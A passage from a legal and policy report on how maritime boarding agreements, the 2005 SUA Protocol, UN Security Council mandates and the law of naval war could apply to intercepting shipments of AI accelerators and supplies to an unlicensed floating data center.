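Under a rule of tacit consent, a state that asks to board a ship may do so if the ship's flag state doesn't respond within a fixed number of hours. This prevents a small registry from blocking a boarding by failing to reply, and it lets a government cooperate without explicitly agreeing. The three registries that together hold 45% of world tonnage have all accepted such a rule in some form. Mongolia, which is landlocked and handles requests through its intelligence agency, has also accepted one, according to the U.S. Department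 of State's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Mongolia*.

The time limit for responding to a request starts when Panama or Mongolia receives it, but the Marshall Islands' four hours start when the commissioner's office acknowledges receipt. The office must acknowledge receipt immediately, but if it never did, the four hours would not begin under the agreement's wording.

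A registry could also meet its deadline without deciding whether the Americans may board. The deadlines in the agreements with the Marshall Islands, Panama and Mongolia apply to confirming the ship's nationality. If an official confirmed within the hour that the ship was Marshallese and promised a decision on boarding later, the Americans could hardly claim that there had been "no response". The agreements with Belize and Croatia avoid this problem by applying the deadline to the boarding decision as well.

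A flag state's silence also permits less than its explicit consent. Under the Marshall Islands and Panama agreements, silence allows the boarding party to inspect documents, question people and search, but does not clearly allow it to detain the ship if the search succeeds. The officers might find the centrifuge parts and still have to wait for the flag state to reply. Mongolia's agreement has a separate clause that lets them hold the ship, cargo and crew until instructions arrive.

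Belize accepted a more cautious version, set out in the Bureau of Nonproliferation's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Belize*. If Belize has not replied after two hours, the Americans must try to find out why. If they cannot reach anyone, they may board to check the ship's papers. They may question the crew and search the ship only once they are satisfied that it is from Belize. Belize can also ask for more time or information, and the agreement sets no limit on the extension.

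Croatia rejected tacit consent. The U.S. Department of State's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Croatia* gives Croatian officials four hours to reply, but the Americans may not board without those officials' express written authorization. Malta's agreement also requires express permission, according to MaltaToday's *AFM withholds US ship-boarding information* (2009). The Bahamas promised its "best efforts" to respond quickly and to confirm or deny a ship's nationality within two hours, but the U.S. Department of State's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with the Bahamas* contains no clause that treats silence as permission. The Congressional Research Service's summary that the agreements "typically" allow two hours to refuse therefore makes them sound more uniform than they are.

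Waiting four hours instead of two for permission to board would seldom matter when the target is a supply run to a floating data center. If the barge lies 250 nautical miles from the coast, a ship making 15 knots needs about 16 hours to reach it from the edge of the territorial sea. A navy already following the ship could wait four hours and still board it about 180 nautical miles short of the barge. A refusal is a far greater obstacle, because every agreement whose terms on this point are known lets the flag state refuse without giving a reason.

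### How often states have used the agreements

The only well-documented public case under these agreements is the *M/V Light* in 2011. Belize answered the American request, so the case did not test the rule that silence counts as consent. No boarding based on tacit consent under any of the agreements is publicly known.

Governments have kept the number of boarding requests secret. In 2009 MaltaToday asked Malta's armed forces how many the United States had made. A spokesperson replied that this was "confidential information shared by the two States". The newspaper added that US congressional reports had called Malta "responsive" to requests related to terrorism, which suggests that the United States had made some requests, though not necessarily under this agreement.

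The treaties do little to make information public. A state that boards a ship must promptly report the results to the flag state, and within ten days under the *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Cyprus*. Most of the agreements also call for a joint review at least once a year. The reports and reviews are shared between the two governments, and Belize's agreement requires both sides to protect their communications from disclosure.

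The missing record could mean that states use the agreements often but secretly, or that nobody needs them. The second explanation is plausible. Officials would rather search containers in port than at sea, and under Croatia's agreement the parties should consider waiting until the ship's next port of call. Smugglers reportedly chose registries that had not signed. A friendly registry may also agree to a boarding that no treaty covers, as Panama did with the tanker *Centuries*, which carried crude oil rather than drugs or weapons material.

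Nobody outside the governments can say how many shipments the agreements have stopped, so their most measurable achievement is the set of commitments itself. The agreements probably save hours in an emergency, and they require each registry to have an office that can take a call at any time.

### New agreements since 2010

The United States does not appear to have signed another boarding agreement for weapons materials since the one with Saint Vincent and the Grenadines in May 2010. The Congressional Research Service still counted eleven in August 2018. By then the largest open registries had signed, and states that wanted a common procedure could join the 2005 SUA Protocol, which has its own optional four-hour rule.

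In May 2026 the United States and Liberia concluded a shiprider agreement, which lets each country's officials travel on the other's vessels for joint operations. According to allAfrica's *Liberia's Blue Economy Receives Boost With Shiprider Agreement*, it is aimed at illegal fishing, drug trafficking, piracy and "other illicit maritime activities". The last phrase is broad, but it would cover shipping accelerators to a barge only if some law forbade the shipment.

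A Liberian shiprider could nevertheless help a navy if Liberia did pass such a law. With the right authority from Monrovia, the officer could approve the search of a Liberian freighter on the spot, so the navy would not have to wait for an answer from Monrovia. But the officer would have to be aboard the right warship and could give consent only on Liberia's behalf.

In October 2025 the European Union's diplomatic service proposed negotiating agreements with flag states that would give European navies advance permission to board tankers in Russia's shadow fleet. No such agreement is known to have been signed. EU missions have instead relied on the right of visit to board tankers without valid flags.

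The EU proposal is closer to the data center problem than the American agreements are, because the cargo is an ordinary commercial product that much of the world still buys. A registry that lets European navies board its tankers may lose those ships to Russia's registry, where many shadow-fleet ships have already gone, and a similar agreement for AI hardware shipments would have the same weakness.

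### Accelerators under the existing definitions

The definition in the Marshall Islands agreement excludes a normal shipment of accelerators because of the words "destined for use in". Racks on their way to a commercial AI cluster are not destined for a weapons program, whether or not the cluster has a license, and neither are generators and fuel for the barge. Croatia, Cyprus, Belize and Mongolia accepted the same wording.

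A government might argue that an AI model could help someone design a biological weapon, and that the chips for training it are therefore related materials. The argument would be sound if the government had evidence that a particular group was building the cluster for that purpose. Without such evidence, the argument would stretch the agreement to cover nearly any large computer, and a registry that earned fees from the ship would have an easy reason to refuse permission to board.

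The Bahamas agreement is an exception because it defines related materials as goods that appear in certain international arrangements, or on either country's national control lists, and that "could be used for" designing, making or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The US export control list includes advanced accelerators, and weapons laboratories use powerful computers for design work. Read literally, the definition could cover a container of such chips, whatever its destination.

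Even this definition would not be enough by itself, because the agreement covers only "illicit" transportation and does not define the word. The word would apply if the exporter broke American export law, but it is much harder to apply to chips that the operator bought and shipped lawfully. However, the Bahamas and the United States can agree to treat further items as related materials without amending the treaty, provided that the items have a possible weapons use.

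The other agreements would need new wording on cargo. The two governments would also have to replace the test for who is receiving it, because an AI company with an unlicensed barge is not a state or group "of proliferation concern". They could name the operators of unlicensed clusters instead, but they would then need a shared rule on licensing. As with an informal pledge, each country would also need its own law against the deliveries.

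The existing agreements cover transportation by sea, which includes towing a barge with 379 racks aboard but not running the barge as a data center once it is moored. Adding accelerators to the list of suspect cargo would therefore let the United States ask to search the supply ships, but not the working cluster. To cover the cluster, the parties would have to add operating one as a separate ground for boarding.

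Panama's 2004 amendment is an encouraging precedent for making such changes quickly. The liaison office, the two-hour deadline and the rules on force already existed, and the new definitions took effect on the day the two governments signed them. However, the amendment's preamble cites existing weapons treaties, and no comparable treaty covers computing hardware.

Flag states can also leave these agreements. The Marshall Islands and Belize must give a year's notice, Panama and Mongolia six months' and Cyprus 90 days'. An operator planning to keep a barge at sea for 20 years might offer a country's registry enough business to make leaving attractive, or register its supply ships in a country that never signed one.

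## The 2005 SUA Protocol on carrying weapons materials by sea

The 2005 SUA Protocol makes it a crime to ship centrifuge parts to a secret enrichment plant, and it gives all its members a common procedure for asking to board each other's ships. The bilateral agreements also set out how a navy gets permission to board, but none of them criminalizes such shipments.

### From the *Achille Lauro* to the protocol

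On October 7, 1985, four Palestinian gunmen seized the Italian cruise ship *Achille Lauro* off Egypt and later murdered an American passenger, Leon Klinghoffer. The attack did not fit the legal definition of piracy. Hamid and Win (2012) point out in *Assessing the Viability of the 2005 Protocol to the Convention* that the hijackers had political rather than private aims and started out aboard the ship instead of attacking from another. States therefore could not use piracy law to prosecute them.

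Austria, Egypt and Italy proposed a treaty to close this gap, and governments adopted it in Rome in March 1988. The Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts against the Safety of Maritime Navigation, or SUA Convention, covers hijacking, bombing and other violence that endangers a ship. A member that finds a suspect on its territory must extradite the suspect or send the case to its own prosecutors.

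The 1988 convention deals with ships as targets. After September 11, 2001, the United States led more than three years of negotiations to extend it to ships that terrorists use as weapons and ships that carry weapons materials. Governments adopted the resulting protocol in London on October 14, 2005. The U.S. Senate's *Protocols of 2005 to the Convention Concerning Safety of Maritime Navigation* (2007) includes the State Department's clause-by-clause analysis.

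The protocol needed 12 members to take effect. Only six states had joined by September 2008, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Protocols of 2005 to the Convention Concerning the Safety of Maritime Navigation* (2008). The protocol entered into force on July 28, 2010. The United States, which had pushed hardest for it, did not ratify it until August 2015. The committee had understood that the government would wait until Congress passed the necessary criminal laws.

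### Members and absentees

The protocol has 55 members, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. The latest is Somalia, which joined in June 2026. The SUA Convention already had 160 members in 2012. The table shows where the protocol's members and non-members matter most for a floating data center.

| Role | Members | Not members |
|---|---|---|
| Large ship registries | Panama, Marshall Islands, Cyprus | Liberia, Singapore, Hong Kong, Malta, Bahamas |
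| Largest shipowning countries | Greece | China, Japan |
| Accelerators and the machines that make them | United States, Netherlands | Taiwan, South Korea, Japan |
| Builders of planned floating data centers | United States | South Korea, Singapore |

Liberia has the largest ship registry, so its absence from the protocol is the most serious gap for shipping. Britain, Italy and Australia signed the protocol but never ratified it, so it does not bind them. Even if Taiwan wanted to join, its lack of diplomatic recognition would make that hard.

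The protocol gives the United States little new access to ships on the main open registries. Of the eleven countries that have bilateral boarding agreements with the United States, five have joined the protocol (Panama, the Marshall Islands, Cyprus, Antigua and Barbuda, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines), and American officers can already use the bilateral procedure with all five. The Defense Department told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the protocol would help with flag states that stayed out of the Proliferation Security Initiative or did not want a bilateral treaty.

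Other navies gain more from the protocol. France and Panama are both parties, so a French frigate can use the protocol's procedure for Panamanian ships without a separate treaty. Otherwise, linking every pair of 55 states would take 1,485 bilateral treaties (55 × 54 ÷ 2).

### The transport offences

Article 3bis contains most of the new crimes. Some concern using a ship to terrorize people, for instance by releasing liquefied natural gas from it. The others concern cargo, and what a prosecutor must prove about the accused's state of mind depends on what the ship was carrying.

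| Cargo | What the accused must have known or intended |
|---|---|
| Explosive or radioactive material | Knew that someone meant to use it, or threaten to use it, to cause death or serious damage in order to intimidate a population or coerce a government |
| A nuclear, chemical or biological weapon | Knew that it was such a weapon |
| Nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process or produce it | Knew that it was for a nuclear explosive, or for nuclear work outside full international inspection |
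| Dual-use equipment, materials, software or technology that "significantly contributes" to designing, making or delivering such a weapon | Intended that it would be used for that purpose |

The dual-use offence has the strictest test because the goods have so many innocent uses. A carrier who knows only that a crate contains vacuum pumps has done nothing wrong, even if the pumps end up in a weapons plant. The case is harder if the carrier knew where the pumps were going but cared only about the freight charge, because the *2005 Protocol to the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts* requires intention, and national courts differ on whether being certain of a result is the same as intending it. The protocol also does not define "significantly contributes", so a court would have to decide whether a few pumps among hundreds were enough.

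The protocol narrows the offences further by defining "transport" to mean "initiate, arrange or exercise effective control" over the movement of a person or item. The drafters wanted to protect ordinary sailors, who seldom know what is in a sealed container. According to the analysis that the U.S. Senate printed, a prosecutor in a dual-use case would have to prove that a sailor knew what the item was, arranged or controlled its movement (by smuggling it aboard, for example) and intended it for a weapon. A sailor who merely found out about the cargo would not be guilty.

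The people most exposed to prosecution are those who organize a shipment from land. Members must be able to hold a company liable if one of its managers commits an offence in that role, and they may not refuse extradition just because they consider the crime political. The protocol does not require members to punish a failed attempt to transport weapons materials, but arranging a shipment already counts as transporting it, so the omission matters less.

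The *BBC China* would have been a strong case under these rules. The centrifuge parts it carried were specially designed for enriching uranium, and the Khan network's members knew the parts were for a secret nuclear program. Those who arranged the voyage would have committed an offence, but the ship's crew probably would not have.

The *So San*'s Scuds came with conventional warheads, and the 2005 SUA Protocol covers missiles only if someone intends them to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. On the facts that became public, Spain and the United States would have found no offence under the protocol and would still have had to let the missiles go.

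The dual-use offence can cover accelerators. Racks sent to a secret warhead laboratory could contribute significantly to a weapon's design, and a person who shipped them for that purpose would be guilty. In the earlier example, the people arranging the 38 containers for the barge intend only to run a commercial AI cluster, so the offence does not cover them. A ban on supplying unlicensed clusters would need its own test of intent.

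Most of the bilateral agreements use a "destined for use in" test, which depends on the buyer and not on the carrier's state of mind. It could therefore be easier to justify searching a ship under those agreements than to convict anyone under the protocol afterwards.

### The exception for nuclear powers

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognizes five nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and forbids its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. Without an exception, the Protocol's new offences would have outlawed some of the five powers' shipments and part of the ordinary nuclear trade.

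Article 3bis therefore exempts nuclear cargo that travels to or from an NPT member, or under its control, if the transfer does not breach that member's obligations under the NPT. The same exemption applies to dual-use goods for nuclear weapons. If the goods are for a missile or other delivery system, the NPT must also allow the member to have the weapon that the system would carry. Parts for a French nuclear missile are exempt, but the centrifuge parts for Libya would not have been, because Libya's secret program violated its obligations as an NPT member.

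There is no similar exemption for chemical and biological weapons, which separate treaties ban for all their members.

When the United States ratified the protocol, it explained its reading of the exception in a statement recorded in the Dutch government's treaty database. On this reading, a ship may carry uranium from a country outside the NPT to one of the five nuclear powers even if no inspectors will monitor it there. A ship may also carry nuclear material from an NPT member to a country outside the treaty, such as India, if the material is for peaceful use and under international inspection.

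Whether a shipment is a crime can depend on which government receives it. According to the analysis printed by the U.S. Senate, the protocol outlaws carrying parts for nuclear delivery systems, except those of the five recognized powers, although the NPT itself does not prohibit this. India and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons but never joined the NPT, have not joined the protocol either. A computing treaty that let a few governments license clusters of any size for themselves would probably meet the same objection to unequal treatment.

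### Fugitives and other passengers

Article 3ter contains the protocol's only offence about carrying people. It applies to anyone who transports a person by ship, knowing that the person has committed an SUA offence or a crime under one of nine listed terrorism treaties, and intending to help that person escape prosecution. The treaties cover crimes such as hijacking aircraft, taking hostages and financing terrorism.

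Several countries have limited even this offence. Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden declared that they would apply it in line with their own exemptions for family members. France also reserved the right not to apply it when the fugitive's crime was a lesser offence, or an act of terrorism punishable by less than ten years in prison.

Article 3ter would not stop a relief crew on its way to a floating data center. The 60 people who run the barge in the earlier example are not fugitives, and the ship's captain is taking them to work, not helping them evade prosecution. The protocol's other provisions do not restrict carrying technicians, even to a weapons program, unless the technicians or the people who send them are taking part in one of its offences.

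Members can add treaties to the protocol's list. A treaty qualifies if it is open to all states, is in force and has been joined by at least 12 of the protocol's members, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The addition takes effect once more than 12 members agree in writing, but it binds only those that formally accept it. If a future treaty made it a crime to run an unlicensed cluster, members could add it to the list to outlaw helping the cluster's operators escape by sea, but the protocol would still not ban taking new staff there.

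### Asking to board under Article 8bis

Suppose a French frigate meets a Panamanian freighter in the Indian Ocean, and the frigate's officers have a tip that the freighter is carrying centrifuge parts to a secret plant. Article 8bis applies outside every state's territorial sea, so they can use it on the high seas or in another country's exclusive economic zone.

The French first need reasonable grounds to suspect that the ship, or someone aboard, has been, is or is about to be involved in one of the offences. They arguably do not need to suspect the captain of anything, because a freighter can be "involved" in a crime that someone on land arranged. They must also consider whether it would be safer to search the ship in its next port.

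France then asks Panama to confirm that the ship is Panamanian. Each member must name an office to handle such requests and give its contact details to the International Maritime Organization. The request should give roughly the same details as one under the Marshall Islands agreement. Panama must acknowledge the request immediately and reply "as expeditiously as possible", but the protocol sets no deadline for the reply.

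If Panama confirms the ship's nationality, it may let the French search the ship, send its own officers to search it, search it jointly with the French, or refuse without giving a reason. It may also attach conditions, such as seeing more of the French evidence first or limiting what the boarding party may do.

If the French find centrifuge parts, they must promptly report this to Panama, along with any evidence of unrelated crimes, and they need Panama's further authorization to detain the ship. Panama may let France prosecute if France has its own jurisdiction over the offence, for example because a suspect is French.

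A flag state can also start the process itself, which suits countries with large ship registries and small navies. If Panama suspected one of its own ships but had no patrol vessel nearby, it could ask France for help, and France would have to use its "best endeavours" to provide it with the means available.

Outside this procedure, a warship may still board a ship without nationality under the right of visit, or board a ship with permission that its flag state gives separately from the protocol. An American destroyer could therefore board a Panamanian-flagged ship under the bilateral agreement between the United States and Panama, which counts Panama's silence for two hours as permission.

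### Force, safeguards and compensation

Only uniformed or clearly identifiable officials from warships, military aircraft or marked government craft may board a ship, and they must show government identification to its master. The protocol limits the use of force much as the Marshall Islands agreement does, in wording its drafters took from a 1995 agreement on high-seas fishing.

The officials again have to protect life, avoid undue delay and let the master contact the owner and the flag state. They must also treat everyone aboard with dignity and consider the flag state's commercial interests and the safety of the ship and its cargo. These duties would limit how the officials handled accelerators. Opening sealed racks on a wet deck could ruin them, and each is worth $3 million, so the officials would have a strong reason to escort the ship to port if the flag state agreed.

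The protocol makes the boarding state pay for losses if its suspicion was unfounded, as the Convention on the Law of the Sea does. It goes beyond the Convention by also making that state pay if its officers acted unlawfully or went further than was reasonable on the information they had. An owner could therefore win compensation for a reckless search even if the cargo turned out to be illegal.

The flag state does not become liable merely by permitting a boarding. This makes it easier for a registry to agree, because a shipowner who loses money has to seek compensation from the boarding state rather than the registry.

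The compensation clause is also not limited to the boarded ship's losses. If a navy wrongly held an LNG supply ship until the barge in the earlier example ran out of fuel, the barge's owner might claim nearly $2 million a day for the idle accelerators, at the rents assumed earlier. The boarding state would answer that the loss was too remote, or that the operator should have kept more fuel.

Collecting the money could be difficult. Members must provide "effective recourse", but according to the U.S. Senate document, each member may decide what form it takes. The United States relies on administrative claims to the Navy or the Coast Guard, not lawsuits. The SUA Convention does provide for arbitration between governments, with the International Court of Justice as a fallback, but France and the United States have both opted out.

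### Tacit consent and the flag state's authority

Members can make two declarations that speed up boarding. In one, a state lets other members board and search its ships if it has not responded within four hours of acknowledging a request to confirm nationality. In the other, it gives general permission in advance, so any member with reasonable grounds may board its ships without waiting for an answer. Neither declaration lets the boarding party detain the ship or arrest anyone, and a state can withdraw either at any time.

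Hamid and Win argue that the four-hour rule conflicts with the flag state's exclusive jurisdiction on the high seas because it lets a navy board a foreign ship without prior authorization. They blame the rule for the protocol's low membership (22 states when they wrote) and recommend revising the protocol to attract more.

The protocol's text does not support the main objection. Article 8bis forbids boarding without the flag state's "express authorization", and the four-hour rule applies only to states that have opted into it. A government that dislikes tacit consent can join the protocol, make no declaration and refuse every request. A flag state that consents in advance is still exercising its exclusive jurisdiction, which includes the power to let others aboard.

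Their explanation for the low membership also looks weaker now. Membership has risen from 22 to 55 without any change to the article, and the newer members include France, Germany, Greece, Norway and the United States. Panama and the Marshall Islands were already members in 2012, and both had accepted tacit consent in their agreements with the United States. A more likely cause of delay is the need for new criminal laws, which held up the United States for years.

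A more modest version of the criticism is that a powerful trading partner could press a small registry into making a declaration it did not really want. This is harder to dismiss, but there is little sign that it has happened. The Dutch government's treaty database records statements by nine members, and none of them accepts the four-hour rule or grants general permission. States send these notifications to the International Maritime Organization, so the database could be missing one, but no member is publicly known to have made either declaration.

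The United States decided early on to make neither declaration, although it had asked Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands for tacit consent. Those partners were unlikely ever to board American ships, but a declaration under the protocol would have given the same rights to every member, and Cuba has been a member since 2014.

Tacit consent therefore provides little of the speed it was supposed to. If Panama did not answer the French frigate, the French would have no permission under the protocol, however long they waited.

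No boarding under Article 8bis is publicly known. Governments may have carried some out in secret, because the protocol requires a report only to the flag state, but they are at least as likely to have found other methods easier. The recent tanker boardings relied on the right of visit or on case-by-case permission from a flag state, and the protocol does not forbid carrying oil.

### Whether a floating data center is a "ship"

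Article 1 defines a ship as "a vessel of any type whatsoever not permanently attached to the sea-bed", including "any other floating craft". The definition does not mention engines, a crew or a minimum size. Most designs for floating data centers would meet it.

- **A barge held in place by thrusters** is not attached to the seabed at all.
- **A moored barge** is attached, but its operator can release the lines and tow it away. An operator might argue that 20 years at one site is permanent. The argument is weak if the barge could leave within days.
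- **A wave-powered node** like Panthalassa's floats freely and steers itself, so it probably counts even though nobody is aboard.
- **A platform standing on fixed legs** is not a ship under this definition.

A barge that meets the definition may still fall outside the 1988 convention, because the protocol left the convention's other limits in place. The convention excludes a ship that its owner has withdrawn from navigation or laid up. It also applies mainly to ships that are navigating, or are scheduled to navigate, beyond a single state's territorial sea. A barge under tow to the high seas clearly qualifies. Once it has been moored there for years as a data center, its owner could argue that it no longer navigates. The counterargument is that an operator who keeps the barge ready to move has not withdrawn it from navigation. No court is known to have decided this question for a floating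 data center.

The boarding procedure also requires the ship to fly the flag or show the registration marks of a member. If the barge were registered in Panama, France could ask Panama for permission to board it, but if it were registered in Liberia, France would need another basis for its request.

Even a barge that passed all these tests could be boarded under the protocol only if there were reasonable grounds to suspect one of the listed offences, and running an unlicensed cluster is not one of them. The protocol's broad definition of a ship is useful mainly as a model for a computing treaty, which could copy it to cover barges without engines and avoid much of the dispute over whether they are ships or installations.

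A platform on legs would still fall outside such a definition. Governments adopted a companion protocol for fixed platforms in 2005 but left out the transport offences and the boarding procedure, which the U.S. Senate document calls "not relevant" to such structures. An operator could exploit this gap by building on legs, but only in fairly shallow water. Most such water lies within 200 nautical miles of a coast, where the platform would need the coastal state's permission.

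## Searches ordered by the Security Council or made in wartime

Under all the arrangements described so far, a state can refuse to let a foreign navy search a ship on its register. A navy can lawfully override that refusal in two main situations. Either the United Nations Security Council has authorized the search, or the navy's country is at war and suspects the ship of helping the enemy.

### How the Council can override a flag state

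Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Security Council can order measures that bind every UN member if it decides that a situation threatens international peace. A decision needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and fails if any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) votes against it. Under Article 103, members' duties under the Charter override their duties under other treaties, so the Council can set aside the flag state's exclusive jurisdiction for a particular purpose.

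The Council did this for an ordinary commercial cargo in 1966. Resolution 221 called on Britain to stop tankers, "by the use of force if necessary", from bringing oil to the port of Beira in Mozambique for Rhodesia's breakaway white-minority government. The Royal Navy patrolled off Beira until 1975, but Rhodesia got its oil through other ports and overland from South Africa. The Beira patrol is a closer precedent for a floating data center than any weapons case, because the oil was objectionable only for its destination. Unlike Rhodesia, a barge on the high seas could not get fuel overland.

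The Council's later resolutions on weapons have mostly left flag states more control.

| Resolution | What it provides | If the flag state refuses a search at sea |
|---|---|---|
| 1540 (2004), all countries | States must pass and enforce laws that keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups | Not covered, because it authorizes no boardings |
| 1929 (2010), Iran | States should inspect suspect cargo in their ports, and may ask to inspect ships on the high seas | No search, and no set penalty |
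| 2375 (2017), North Korea | States should inspect suspect ships on the high seas with the flag state's consent | The flag state must send the ship to a port for inspection, or the ship risks sanctions and removal from the register |
| 2292 (2016), Libya | States may inspect suspect ships off Libya after good-faith efforts to get consent | The inspection may go ahead |

Resolution 1540 came out of the same American campaign as the Proliferation Security Initiative. China had an explicit reference to interdiction removed from the draft, so the resolution works through each country's own laws and border controls. A similar resolution on computing could still be valuable, because the Council could require all UN members to pass laws against supplying unlicensed clusters. A pledge or boarding agreement would depend on those laws.

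Resolution 1929 requires states to forbid their companies to refuel or service Iranian-owned or chartered ships that they reasonably suspect of carrying banned goods. A similar rule could stop fuel sales to a barge without anyone having to board it.

The penalties in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2375 (2017)* are stronger. If the flag state neither consents to an inspection nor sends the ship to port, the Council's North Korea sanctions committee must consider listing the ship for an asset freeze. If the committee lists it, the flag state must deregister it immediately. Unless another registry accepted the ship, it would then have no nationality, and a warship could board it under the right of visit. But the committee decides by consensus, so any member can block the listing, and the cargo would probably have arrived long before any decision.

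### The Libya mandate

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2292 (2016)* went furthest, letting states inspect ships on the high seas off Libya if they had reasonable grounds to believe the ships were carrying arms to or from the country in breach of an embargo. States had to try in good faith to get the flag state's consent first, but they could inspect without it. Inspectors could use "all measures commensurate to the specific circumstances" and divert the ship to a port that agreed to receive it, and they had to seize any banned arms. Government ships were exempt.

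In practice, the EU's naval mission IRINI was reluctant to search over a flag state's objection. In November 2020 it asked Turkey for permission to inspect the freighter *Roseline A* and waited five hours without an answer. A team from a German frigate then boarded the ship. Turkey formally refused during the search, and the mission called it off, although the resolution arguably allowed the team to continue. The team had found no weapons by then, and Turkey is a NATO ally of most of the countries involved.

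According to the July activity report from EUNAVFOR MED IRINI (2026), the mission has questioned 24,882 merchant ships by radio since 2020, boarded and inspected 33 suspect ships, and seized three cargoes. Port authorities in the EU carried out another 82 inspections on its recommendation. The report describes these results as proof of effectiveness, but they do not show how many arms got through. Africanews' *UN Security Council renews authorisation for inspections to enforce Libya arms embargo* (2025) reported that Algeria and China had criticized the operation for "insufficient transparency and effectiveness".

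The authorization ended in May 2026 without a veto. The Council had been renewing it for six months at a time, with Russia and China abstaining in May 2025. France and Greece apparently chose not to ask for another renewal, according to Libya Security Monitor's *Operation IRINI continues after UN mandate expires without extension request from EU* (2026). EU institutions had discussed giving IRINI a legal basis that Russia could not interfere with, partly so that it could act against Russia's shadow fleet. The arms embargo is still in force, but IRINI can now only gather information about arms shipments, visit ships whose masters agree, and check the flags of ships that may be stateless.

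### How North Korea obtained fuel at sea

Resolution 2375 limited North Korea's imports of refined petroleum to 500,000 barrels in the last three months of 2017 and 2 million barrels per year from 2018. It also required states to stop their citizens, companies and ships from transferring any goods at sea to or from North Korean-flagged ships.

The Council adopted these rules on September 11, 2017. On October 19 the Hong Kong-flagged tanker *Lighthouse Winmore* pumped about 600 tonnes of refined petroleum into a North Korean ship, the *Sam Jong 2*, on the open sea. The tanker had loaded the fuel at Yeosu in South Korea and declared Taiwan as its destination. South Korean officials detained it when it returned to Yeosu in November, but it had already transferred the fuel.

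The transfer worked because neither ship was easy to search. Until they met, the tanker had a valid flag and papers for a lawful destination. Afterwards the fuel was on a ship whose flag state would never consent to a search. UN investigators later found that ships in this trade switched off their tracking transponders, changed their names or broadcast another ship's identity. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that had been documenting these methods.

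An operator could supply a floating data center in the same way. A tanker with papers for Singapore could transfer its fuel to the operator's own supply ship hundreds of miles from the barge. The supply ship's trip to the barge would be harder to hide, because satellites can watch a barge that stays in one place. But the supply ship would probably fly the flag of a government that refuses searches, so a mandate that required the flag state's consent would not get the ship searched.

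### The dispute over the Iran sanctions

The Council suspended Resolution 1929 and five other resolutions on Iran as part of a 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear program. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the agreement, had an unusual "snapback" clause. If a party to the agreement reported serious violations by Iran, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia and China therefore could not use a veto to stop the sanctions from returning.

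France, Germany and Britain started the process in August 2025. On September 26 China and Russia proposed extending the agreement by six months, but the Council rejected the proposal by nine votes to four, with two abstentions, according to Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025). Britain later told the Council that all six resolutions had come back into force on September 28, according to a United Nations transcript. Russia's deputy ambassador had already said that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", RFE/RL (2025) reported. Russia and China say the Europeans could not invoke the clause because they had broken the agreement themselves.

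The text favors the European position, because any party to the agreement could start the process and the three countries were still parties. But Russia and China can make the restored sanctions hard to enforce. They tried to stop the Council from discussing its Iran sanctions committee but lost the vote 11 to 2, according to Dawn, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. On September 17, 2026, the United States tried to extend the mandate of the experts who monitor the sanctions. The draft received 11 votes, but Russia and China vetoed it. Russia said that Resolution 2231 had expired in October 2025, leaving no legal basis even for the meeting, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

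The dispute makes less difference at sea than in port because Resolution 1929 never allowed searches on the high seas without consent. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Intercepts Ship Carrying Chinese Missile Components to Iran* (2025) lists four ships that, according to European intelligence sources, carried 2,000 tons of sodium perchlorate, a rocket propellant ingredient, from China to Iran. All four arrived after September 28, 2025.

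### The November 2025 boarding

In November 2025, American special forces boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean, seized dual-use goods on their way from China to Iran, and destroyed them. US officials said the goods were for companies that buy equipment for Iran's missile program (Faucon and Seligman, 2025, *U.S. Forces Raid Ship, Seize Cargo Headed to Iran from China*). The cargo reportedly included spectrometers and gyroscopes, which can make missiles more accurate.

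The officials did not name the ship. According to The Maritime Executive, it was probably the *Honestar*, a Panamanian-flagged freighter previously called the *Shun Kai Xing*. The US Treasury had sanctioned that ship on November 12 for carrying a machine used to make gyroscopes. This is a reasonable guess, but no official has confirmed it.

No official explanation of the legal basis is publicly known either. The Maritime Executive argues that the operation conformed to Resolution 1929. If the resolution is in force, it could justify destroying the cargo, because it requires states to seize and dispose of banned goods they find, but it could not justify boarding the ship without the flag state's consent. If the ship was Panamanian, the United States could have asked Panama for permission under their 2004 agreement and boarded if Panama did not reply within two hours. However, the agreement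 covers parts for missiles that deliver weapons of mass destruction, and American officials said the goods had uses in conventional weapons, so Panama might have had to give separate permission. The ship may instead have been stateless.

This is an encouraging practical precedent for intercepting accelerators. A small team removed a few crates of dual-use equipment from a merchant ship, and neither the shipowner nor the flag state is known to have challenged it. But it is a poor legal precedent, because another government cannot tell which rule it would be following unless Washington explains its reasoning.

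### Blockade, visit and contraband

During an armed conflict between states, the law of naval war supplements the peacetime rules. This law developed mainly through custom and gives the warring states, called belligerents, powers over the ships of neutral countries.

A blockade closes an enemy's ports or coast to all ships, whatever they carry. The blockading state must announce it, have enough forces to make it effective, and apply it equally to ships of every flag. The state may not use a blockade to starve civilians. It may capture a ship that tries to get through, and may attack the ship if it resists after a warning.

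Visit and search can take place farther from the enemy's coast. A belligerent warship may stop a neutral merchant ship anywhere outside neutral territorial waters, without the flag state's permission, to find out whether it is carrying contraband, meaning goods bound for the enemy that can serve its war effort. If the warship finds contraband, it can capture the cargo and sometimes the ship. Traditionally, a prize court in the captor's country then decides whether the capture was lawful.

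Belligerents have long distinguished two kinds of contraband. Weapons and other plainly military goods are absolute contraband, which a navy may capture if they are going to enemy territory. Food, fuel and other goods with civilian uses are conditional contraband, and the navy must also show that they are meant for the enemy's armed forces or government. The 1909 London Declaration set out this distinction but never entered into force. In the two world wars, governments put so many goods on their contraband lists that the distinction nearly disappeared.

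### The blockade of Iran

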